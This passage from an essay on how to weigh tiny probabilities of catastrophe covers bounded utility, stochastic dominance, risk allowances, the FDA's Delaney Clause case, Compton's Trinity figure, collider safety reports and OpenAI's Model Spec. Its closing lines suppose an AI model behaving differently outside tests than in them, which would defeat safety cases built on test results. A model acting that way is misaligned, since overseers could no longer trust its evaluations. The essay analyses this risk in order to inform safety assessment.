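Another approach counts every probability, however small, but caps how much any loss can count. If no loss could count as more than 10¹⁷ deaths, a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of catastrophe would count as at most 100 expected deaths, so a programme that carried that risk but saved 1,000 lives would go ahead. Catastrophe would still weigh heavily, but large enough benefits could outweigh it.

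Kosonen explains that the standard axioms of expected utility theory already imply a ceiling on utility if they apply to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. If there were no ceiling, we could list outcomes worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and build a gamble that gives the *k*th outcome with probability 1/2ᵏ. Its expected utility would be infinite. The continuity axiom requires that some mixture of this gamble with a terrible outcome be worse than an ordinary day. But any mixture that includes the gamble, however small its probability, has infinite expected utility and is therefore better than the ordinary day. So utility must have an upper limit, and the same argument with losses shows that it has a lower one.

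Whether a ceiling helps the official depends on what it limits. Suppose it limits the total value of the world, and a world with *N* happy lives has the value

*N* ÷ (*N* + 10¹²),

which approaches 1 as *N* grows. Let the future contain 10²⁰ lives if humanity survives, and count a catastrophe as zero. Without a ceiling, a programme would have to save 100,000 lives to make up for a 10⁻¹⁵ risk. With this one it would have to save about 10 trillion. A catastrophe costs nearly the whole scale, while one more life in a world already close to the ceiling adds almost nothing. A ceiling on totals therefore protects Pascal from the mugger's ever larger promises but makes the official's position worse.

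*Beyond Existential Risk* adds that a bounded scale may make little practical difference. If the universe contains a vast population elsewhere, everything humanity could gain or lose falls on a small stretch of the curve, and that stretch is nearly straight. The official would then again need about 100,000 lives.

Kosonen lists several stranger results of bounded theories. Suppose a coin toss will create a great many happy lives if it lands heads and give one person a headache if it lands tails. Another option creates far more happy lives on heads but gives two people headaches on tails. Near the upper limit on value, the extra lives can count for less than the extra headache. Or suppose one option creates many happy lives if humanity's past was great, which is likely, and another creates a few if the past was mediocre, which is unlikely. A bounded theory may favour the second, because a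 great past already brings total value close to the limit, so the many new lives add very little.

Kosonen's own main result is that a theory that adds up everyone's well-being and then puts the total on a bounded scale sometimes prefers a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some. A case with two people and a fair coin shows how. The figures are years of happy life, and each year is worth the same to the person who lives it.

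| | Heads | Tails | Expected years for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Ann 10, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 10 | 5 |
| Together | Ann 11, Bob 11 | Ann 0, Bob 0 | 5.5 |

Ann and Bob would each do better under "Together". But if a total of *W* years has the value *W* ÷ (*W* + 10), "Separate" is worth 0.5 for certain, while "Together" has an even chance of 0.69 or nothing, for an expected value of only 0.34. The theory ranks "Separate" higher because its total is certain, though nobody experiences the total. Kosonen shows that the conflict also arises when people are averse to risk in their own lives.

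Cutoffs have the same fault, so this doesn't favour them over ceilings. In another of Kosonen's cases, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone gets a few seconds of excitement and a negligible chance of being hit. If a cutoff excludes that chance, the shot is better for each person, even though the bullet will almost certainly hit somebody.

### Stochastic dominance on its own

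On Tarsney's theory in *Exceeding Expectations*, an option is permissible if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it. If nothing else in the universe were uncertain, someone could permissibly choose a 51% chance of saving ten people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

Uncertainty about the rest of the universe makes the theory much stricter, just as an unknown past can make a long shot dominate a sure good. Suppose we can either do nothing or take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. If the value of the rest of the universe is uncertain enough that neighbouring totals are about equally likely, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given total, and doing nothing becomes impermissible.

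Tarsney calculates how close this comes to expected value. He assumes a 95% chance that the background value is within 500 lives of zero, an unrealistically narrow range for the universe, and a one-half chance that the gamble causes a death.

| If it succeeds, the gamble saves | Expected value favours it above | Dominance requires it above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | a 25% chance of success | a 25.2% chance |
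| 2,000 lives | a 0.025% chance | a 0.30% chance |

For ordinary gambles the two rules almost coincide. For the long shot, dominance requires a probability about twelve times higher than the other rule does, and between those two thresholds either choice is permissible. When the alternative is saving some lives for sure, a long shot at an astronomical prize becomes mandatory only if its probability exceeds roughly the number of lives saved for sure divided by the spread of the background. Making the prize bigger hardly changes this threshold. Tarsney thinks the spread must be at least a billion lives, so someone who can save one life for sure may turn down any prize at odds much worse than one in a billion.

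Shivani's $10,000 could save 2.5 lives through bed nets or cut the risk of extinction from AI by 1 in 10 billion. With a spread of a billion lives, the line is at about 1 in 400 million. The reduction in risk falls below that line, so she may make either gift. With a spread well above 25 billion, she would have to give to AI safety. With 10²⁰ lives at stake, the official may either start or refuse the programme unless the spread approaches 10¹⁸ lives.

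Tarsney defends this dependence on remote facts with the case of Methuselah, the only conscious being in his universe, who can have 100 happy years for sure or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But if a box will also add or subtract a random number of years, typically in the thousands, the sure option no longer guarantees him 100 good years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching whatever total he hopes for. This is a convincing reason for Methuselah to gamble, because all the years are his, but it is less obvious that Shivani should think of the universe's total value as he thinks of his own life.

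Dominance can also be combined with a lexical ranking of outcomes. Suppose the official ranks every world with an existential catastrophe below every world without one, and the programme is the only possible source of a catastrophe. If the uncertainty about other lives follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of a billion, refusing the programme dominates once its added risk exceeds about 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. Below that, the official may start the programme or refuse it. The official can therefore accept a 10⁻¹⁵ risk while ranking outcomes as strictly as before.

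A drawback is that the theory never requires the official to save the 1,000 lives, even if the added risk is 10⁻⁵⁰. It also permits alarmingly large total risks. The official may approve a million programmes that each save 1,000 people at an independent risk of 9 × 10⁻⁷, although together they would have a 59% chance of causing a catastrophe while saving a billion people. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to leave choices undefined wherever neither option dominates, and would keep dominance as a backup for cases in which expected values fail. Dominance works well as a backup when two acts each risk an infinite loss. Their expected values are equally bad, but dominance still favours the act with the smaller risk, other things being equal.

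### Spending a risk allowance

The official could keep the added chance of catastrophe below a fixed limit, rather than minimise it, and choose whatever does the most good within that limit. Unlike a cutoff, the limit counts even the smallest risks, so every programme uses up some of the allowance.

Suppose a health department may add 10 × 10⁻¹² to the chance of catastrophe and has these proposals:

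| Proposal | Lives saved | Added risk, in units of 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Original health programme | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Vaccine research | 7,700 | 7 |
| New hospitals | 5,000 | 5 |
| Clean water | 3,600 | 4 |
| Laboratory security | 0 | −3 |

The original programme adds almost no risk, so it goes ahead. Without laboratory security, the best plan adds the hospitals and the water, saving 9,600 people in all at a risk of 9.001 units. Vaccine research saves more people per unit of risk than either, but it leaves too little room for anything else. Laboratory security saves nobody directly, but it frees three units of risk, so the department can pair the research with the hospitals and save 13,700 people, again at 9.001 units.

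This limit handles repetition better than a cutoff does. Of a billion acts that each add 10⁻¹³, the department could approve about 100 before it had to stop or take offsetting precautions. The limit also gives the official a reason to make the world safer, but only while it binds. A department far below the limit would have no reason under the rule to improve laboratory security, even if doing so were nearly free, because the rule treats all chances of catastrophe below the limit alike. At the limit, the rule is as strict as before and forbids adding another 10⁻¹⁵, whatever that would achieve. Stefánsson's trilemma about sharp lines applies there too.

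Someone also has to choose the limit and divide it up. The limit can't apply to the whole chance of catastrophe, because if Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for this century is roughly right, humanity is already over the limit. It has to apply to added risk, which again requires a baseline. A limit that renews each century also doesn't cap the total. If every century added the 1 in 10,000 it was allowed, the chance of catastrophe over a million years would be 63%. To cap the total permanently, the allowance would have to shrink, for example by letting each century use half of what is left, and it is hard to see why people born later should be allowed so much less.

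Judging choices as a series doesn't by itself favour an allowance, since Zhao uses the same idea to defend expected value. An expected-value maximiser would count each unit of risk as equal to a fixed number of lives instead of rationing risk. By accepting clean water, the department takes on four units of risk to save 3,600 lives, which implies that it values avoiding a catastrophe at no more than 9 × 10¹⁴ lives. Another department with the same allowance and better projects might turn down some that would save ten times as many lives per unit of risk. Letting departments trade their allowances would save more people at the same total risk, and would bring the system close to a single rate for weighing risk against lives.

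### Moonshots and muggings

Some long shots seem worth taking at odds no better than the mugger's. In Kaczmarek's Moonshot case, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She promises to release it in exchange for someone's pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for the same change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have equal expected value. He would pay the warlord and refuse the man, and he expects most people to agree.

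No cutoff on probability can separate offers whose chances are equally small. Kaczmarek argues that snow in Los Angeles would be surprising but fit our understanding of the world, whereas a working spell would force us to abandon that understanding. He first proposes measuring how far a possibility is from our best model of the world and letting people ignore any that are far enough away. This fails when people are unsure which model is right. Suppose a device built in a garage would destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is. Someone who gives each theory a 50% chance might average the disaster's distance from the two models, find it far enough away to ignore, and switch the device on.

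His final rule therefore brings probability back in. It lets people ignore outlandish outcomes, meaning those that can happen only according to models that the person scarcely believes, even taken together. The rule doesn't let the garage device's owner ignore it, because string theory isn't a fringe hypothesis to them. It doesn't let people ignore the snow either, because ordinary meteorology allows it. Martin Smith's rule about abnormality is similar, but Kaczmarek thinks Smith would allow people to ignore the snow.

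The rule only partly meets the demand to do without a cutoff, because it applies one to the probability of the models instead of the probability of the outcome. Someone still has to say how small a "tiny share" is. Whether the official may ignore the 10⁻¹⁵ risk now depends on where it comes from. The official may ignore it if the programme could end humanity only by waking a sleeping demon, but if a laboratory accident that ordinary biology allows could do so, the risk counts in full and a strict priority again forbids the programme.

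Kaczmarek's distinction works better alongside expected value. It stops the mugger from winning by inflating the promise, because promises beyond some size fit no credible model. The warlord may also be lying, but that is an ordinary risk that her victims can estimate. The rule is weakest for dangers that would overturn current science. It classifies a catastrophe as outlandish if only a discredited theory predicts it, so people who followed the rule would feel free to ignore the disasters that their best theories had missed.

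### Is survival all that matters?

All these methods are meant to make room for other goods alongside an overriding concern with catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi question whether that concern should be overriding even for someone who thinks only about the long term. By their formula, if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 5 in 6, cutting the risk by one percentage point does as much good as making the future 1.2% better if catastrophe is avoided.

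*Beyond Existential Risk* therefore tests maxipok as a claim about the most important decisions, namely that whatever does nearly the most good overall must also do nearly the most to reduce existential risk. That would hold if futures divided sharply into very good and nearly worthless ones, as Bostrom suggested, and nothing we did could produce one in between. The paper calls this assumption Dichotomy and considers three reasons to believe it.

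Perhaps any civilisation that advances far enough is drawn towards the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments.

Perhaps value has a ceiling that most futures in which humanity survives come close to, but that the present world is not already near. There seems to be no matching limit to how bad suffering can be, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If a pleasant civilisation in one solar system is near the ceiling, then filling the 10²² star systems within reach with misery would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a minute chance of that would make human survival bad in expectation, so extinction would be something to promote. One reader thinks such a future very unlikely, because people whose lives were that bad would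 end them, except where someone created suffering deliberately as a threat.

Or perhaps the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any other, so that only a civilisation devoted to it achieves much. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this but don't think it would establish Dichotomy. Different groups may settle different stars, and the future could have any fraction of the possible value, depending on which groups got which stars. The same reader objects that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out, leaving most surviving futures about equally good. That is right if the groups' values are independent, but a treaty or an ideology that shaped most of them at the start would move the average.

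MacAskill and Assadi think that permanent arrangements are at least as likely as extinction this century. This counts against defending maxipok on the grounds that dictatorships and ideologies eventually pass and only extinction has lasting effects. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies for changes, and a star system may be so easy to defend that its first owners keep it for good. MacAskill and Assadi think people who care about the long term should work on any decision that could change the future's expected value by a thousandth, including decisions about the legal rights of digital minds and the division of space.

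Several replies to the paper defend a weaker maxipok. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which can be worth following despite counterexamples if it gives better guidance than the alternatives. MacAskill and Assadi show that it sometimes fails, but not that people who tried to improve the future in other ways would do better. Another reply is that most permanent arrangements that fall short of the best outcomes would lose over 90% of the future's value. If so, they would be existential catastrophes themselves, and preventing them would already be part of following maxipok. This narrows the disagreement to an empirical question about how much value the likely mistakes would lose, on which nobody has much evidence.

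The most practical reply is that the United States, China and Russia could plausibly agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values should shape it permanently. A government that set out to improve the future beyond ensuring survival would have to choose whose idea of improvement to use, and its rivals might see that choice as a threat.

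## How have regulators, physicists and AI developers drawn such lines?

Outside philosophy, people have had to decide which small risks to ignore before a company could sell a product or physicists could start a machine. In 1986 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to add a cutoff to an absolute ban meant to prevent cancer, similar to the cutoff the official wanted for catastrophe.

### A ban on anything that causes cancer

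The ban came from the Delaney Clause, which Congress wrote into American law on food additives, colour additives and animal drugs. The version for colour additives, from 1960, forbids the FDA to approve any colouring that it finds "to induce cancer in man or animal", with no exception for small doses or small probabilities. Laboratories test dyes on animals at doses far above what people would encounter, so a dye can fail even if its risk to people is minute.

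Two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, failed in this way. A panel of government scientists then estimated users' lifetime risk of cancer. Its worst-case figures were 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red, according to *Public Citizen v. Young* (D.C. Cir. 1987), the federal appeals court ruling that decided the matter. The FDA approved both dyes under the legal doctrine of *de minimis*, which holds that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles. It said that any lifetime risk below one in a million would generally count as trivial. The agency had been moving in this direction for at least a year. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* describes how in June 1985 the FDA gave up the principle that no risk from an added carcinogen is acceptable and allowed minimal risks.

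The consumer group Public Citizen sued. The judges agreed that the risks were trivial, and noted that eating one peanut with the permitted level of mould toxins every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of liver cancer. They still overturned the approvals, "with some reluctance". Courts can usually read a *de minimis* exception into a law unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", and the judges concluded that here it had. The law requires the FDA to weigh factors such as probable exposure and cumulative effects for every other hazard of colourings, but a finding that a colouring causes cancer automatically leads to a ban. Scientists had asked a House committee for a power to allow minute amounts, but the committee refused because the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, testified that nobody knew how to set a safe dose.

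The FDA also tried to build the cutoff into the definition of "induce cancer." According to a Justice Department brief, the agency argued that a substance that poses only a *de minimis* risk to animals doesn't induce cancer in them. The judges rejected this too, because the agency had already found that both dyes gave laboratory animals cancer.

The clause gives cancer from additives something close to lexical priority over other dangers, and the D.C. Circuit pointed out how this could lead to more deaths. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to a dye that is toxic in another way and has a risk of 1 in 10 million, which would double the danger to the customer. An official who puts existential catastrophe first could make the same mistake by banning one cause of catastrophe instead of comparing the total chance of catastrophe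 under each option.

The ruling also undermines the common argument that cutoffs save effort. The FDA could call the risk trivial only after it had both the animal tests and a full risk assessment, so applying the exception took more work than applying the ban.

Whether one in a million is negligible depends on whether the FDA considers the risk to each person or the number of cases across the population. The judges considered how risks add up for a single consumer, and worked out that someone would have to be exposed to more than 2,000 chemicals at the FDA's limit to reach a hundredth of the risk from smoking. But the cutoff applied to one additive and one person at a time. If 240 million Americans each ran a one-in-a-million risk, about 240 of them would get cancer. By the panel's worst-case figures, the red dye would cause about 27 cases and the orange dye would most likely cause none.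 A regulator who counted cases across the country might therefore have approved only the orange dye.

The judges had told the FDA to ask Congress for relief. In 1996 Congress considered a bill that the *Washington Post* said would effectively abolish the Delaney Clause. Turner (2011), a lawyer who had written a book about the FDA, disputes that description. The provisions he discusses are much narrower and concern the cancer risk from pesticide residues in raw and processed foods.

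### Setting fire to the air

The best-known numerical limit on a risk of human extinction is attributed to Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. In Compton's later account, which Nautilus retells, Robert Oppenheimer told him that scientists working on the bomb had raised an alarming possibility. An atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air. Because light atoms release energy when they fuse, the reaction could then spread around the planet.

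Compton described his decision to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published the interview in 1959. According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Compton would have stopped the test if anyone had proved that the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, but the calculated chance turned out slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

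There is little sign that anyone used either number at the time. In their wartime analysis, Emil Konopinski and two colleagues argued from established physics that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work, but they gave no estimate of the risk and nothing from which to derive one. In 2000 Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Hans Bethe, a leading figure in the wartime work, about Compton's figure. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

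Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected an account that made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's life. If he did say it, the number shows roughly how much risk one senior physicist thought tolerable in hindsight, but it is poor evidence that anyone used a rule to decide anything in 1945. The limit also looks suspiciously convenient because the estimate only just satisfies it, especially since no known calculation produced the estimate.

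The FDA described risks below its cutoff as "effectively no risk". Compton's limit, if it was one, was instead an exception to a strict priority. He told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which, taken literally, would have ruled out the test at any positive probability. The exception let the test go ahead if the risk was below three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of that size meant an expected loss of nearly 7,000 lives, which Compton could regard as acceptable in a world war but hardly as negligible. By Kent's account, the limit also applied only if somebody *proved* the risk was higher, so the test could go ahead if nobody knew the risk.

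The reported limit didn't cover later tests. This matters little for bombs of the same design, because whether air can burn under those conditions doesn't change from one test to the next. One test without a fire therefore removes most of the reason to worry about another, though a much hotter bomb would raise the question again because it would create different conditions.

### Multiplying a small bound by six billion

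In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The disaster physicists examined most closely involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many "strange" quarks, particles that ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and grow by absorbing them, possibly until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter.

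Brookhaven's director asked four physicists for a report. One of them, Frank Wilczek, had already discussed strangelets in print and called a disaster "not plausible", according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argue that a disaster would require four unlikely conditions to all hold. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to be dangerous, a collision would have to produce such a lump, and the stable form of strange matter would have to be negatively charged.

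They also pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon's surface for about five billion years, causing vast numbers of similar collisions, without turning it into strange matter. But a strangelet produced there would probably move so fast that it would break up, whereas one produced at RHIC, where two beams meet head-on, might be almost at rest.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) closed this gap by looking at cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars and eventually blow the stars up. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and they would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half. So fewer than one collision in 10¹⁹ produces a dangerous strangelet. RHIC would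 cause about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the chance of disaster over ten years is below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

Kent multiplied each bound by the six billion people then alive. The table shows the resulting upper limits on expected deaths over RHIC's planned ten years.

| Source of the bound | Chance of catastrophe is below | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
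| Dar and colleagues, fast destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

These are upper limits, and Kent stresses that the true risk may well be zero. But a laboratory that relies only on such a bound should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. Kent doubts that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

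The physicists' remarks suggest that nobody had thought much about what level of risk was acceptable. In the first version of their report, the Brookhaven committee said a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the remark after Kent criticised it. In the revised version, they declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable and based their case for safety on the physics, which they thought ruled out a disaster beyond reasonable concern.

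Dar and colleagues overlooked how small annual risks accumulate when they wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. At their upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, a run that long would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, which means a 63% chance of at least one. Their evidence therefore couldn't rule out that such a run would probably destroy the Earth.

Kent looked for a better standard in British rules on radioactive waste. Those rules allow a risk of at most one in a million per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. A catastrophe that killed six billion people would cause roughly a billion times as many deaths, so a consistent limit would be about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If humanity might otherwise last for the billion years the Earth has left, at a population of ten billion, some 10¹⁷ lives are at stake and the limit drops to 10⁻²² per year. Because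 this standard limits expected deaths, the permitted probability falls as the number of lives at stake grows. It is also far stricter than the FDA's rule would be. Under Dar and colleagues' main bound, each person's risk from RHIC is one-fiftieth of one in a million, so a regulator who considered only individual risk could ignore it.

One could object that a standard this strict would stop physics altogether, along with much else. Kent accepts that knowledge from RHIC has value and might even save lives, and that a full comparison of harms and benefits might justify a higher risk. But that comparison would show that the risk was worth taking, whereas the laboratories had told the public that it was negligible. Álvaro De Rújula, who helped make the 500-million-year claim, thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

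Some people at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, discussed an "asteroid test", which would allow an experiment if its risk was lower than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent replies that everyone alive today will die of natural causes within about 120 years, yet nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year on the ground that so few extra deaths are hard to notice. He wants society to agree on limits before anyone proposes an experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to check whether it meets them. For RHIC, people who worked in the field judged the risk against standards they chose themselves.

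### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even the 10⁻¹⁵ limit assumes that somebody can show a risk to be that low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a safety report gives only the probability of disaster *if its argument is sound*. Write *X* for the disaster and *A* for the argument's being sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*).

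Suppose a report gives the risk of disaster as one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's figure and makes up nearly all of the total risk.

The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. A statistical model of medical journals suggested that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never meet the standard for retraction. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high and obvious. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the fallout killed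 a Japanese fisherman. The strangelet argument of Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is over 100,000 times the risk it was meant to bound.

RHIC's safety case had a flaw. Jaffe and colleagues had argued that if particle collisions could make empty space decay into a more stable state, cosmic rays would have triggered the decay long ago. They put the chance of RHIC triggering it below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only observe a planet that has survived, so its survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they bounded the risk from accelerators at 10⁻¹² per year. That is still small, but over ten years it is more than 24 orders of magnitude above the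 earlier bound on vacuum decay.

The problem for cutoffs doesn't depend on the exact inputs. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, it can bring a risk below the official's 10⁻¹² only if disaster would still have a probability below 10⁻⁹ *given the flaw*. Showing that would take a separate argument, which could also be flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Such a figure describes the physics theory, not how confident anyone should be that the collider is safe. An earlier article by Kent, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, called even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarmingly high when the aim is to rule out the end of the world.

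Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, where the main fear was a black hole. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster must stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could claim it was that low without further argument, and concluded that the existing report shouldn't be treated as the final safety assessment.

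Several independent arguments for safety are much better than one. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three for the collider. Any microscopic black holes it produced should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth, which has survived. If both claims were wrong, black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If three fully independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. Arguments about the same physics are rarely that independent, but together they are still far stronger than any one of them.

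Ord and colleagues explain why people may still drop a pencil even if no argument can exclude a disaster entirely. A pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so dropping it seems exactly as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one. Greaves made the same appeal to symmetry for pens. Under a strict priority on avoiding catastrophe, the argument works only if the symmetry is exact. It may also apply to the health programme, if nobody can name a way for the programme to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't apply to a collider, because physicists could describe step by step how one might destroy the Earth.

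### Firm boundaries for AI models

AI developers also write rules about severe harms. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included the principle that they must never facilitate critical or high-severity harms (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version organised around five values, including harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does.

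Like American law on food colourings, that approach applies absolute rules to a few dangers and weighs consequences for the rest. The word "foreseeable" also acts partly as a cutoff, because it excludes far-fetched chains of events. But it sets no probability, and it seems closer to Martin Smith's test of how much explanation an outcome would need. For example, a model that answers a question about fertiliser can foresee that some askers want to build a bomb, even if only one in a million does.

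Like any absolute prohibition, a firm boundary needs a threshold for how likely a violation must be before the boundary applies. Otherwise, a model could never teach chemistry. If the threshold is vague, the most useful examples are hard cases, because they could show where the boundary lies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

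OpenAI is better placed than the model to count risks that add up across replies, because the model decides on one reply at a time, while OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries for all of them. OpenAI therefore can't excuse the total risk by pointing out how little each reply adds.

Whether a company should build a model is a separate question from how the model should behave. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to the decision to build, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". It also compares the situation to the launch of the *Challenger* space shuttle. The engineers who warned against that launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

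The AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is over 16,000 times the three-in-a-million figure attributed to Compton. When the risk is that high, a government or company needs a limit on how much risk to accept rather than a cutoff for ignoring it, and somebody would have to show that a given model meets the limit.

The formula from Ord and colleagues shows why that is difficult. Suppose a developer's safety case estimates a one in a million chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe, which is below Compton's limit. If there is a 1% chance that the safety case is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times the limit. The developer could add a second safety case based on different evidence, as the collider physicists did. But if both rely on how the model behaved in tests, both would fail if the model behaved differently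 outside tests.
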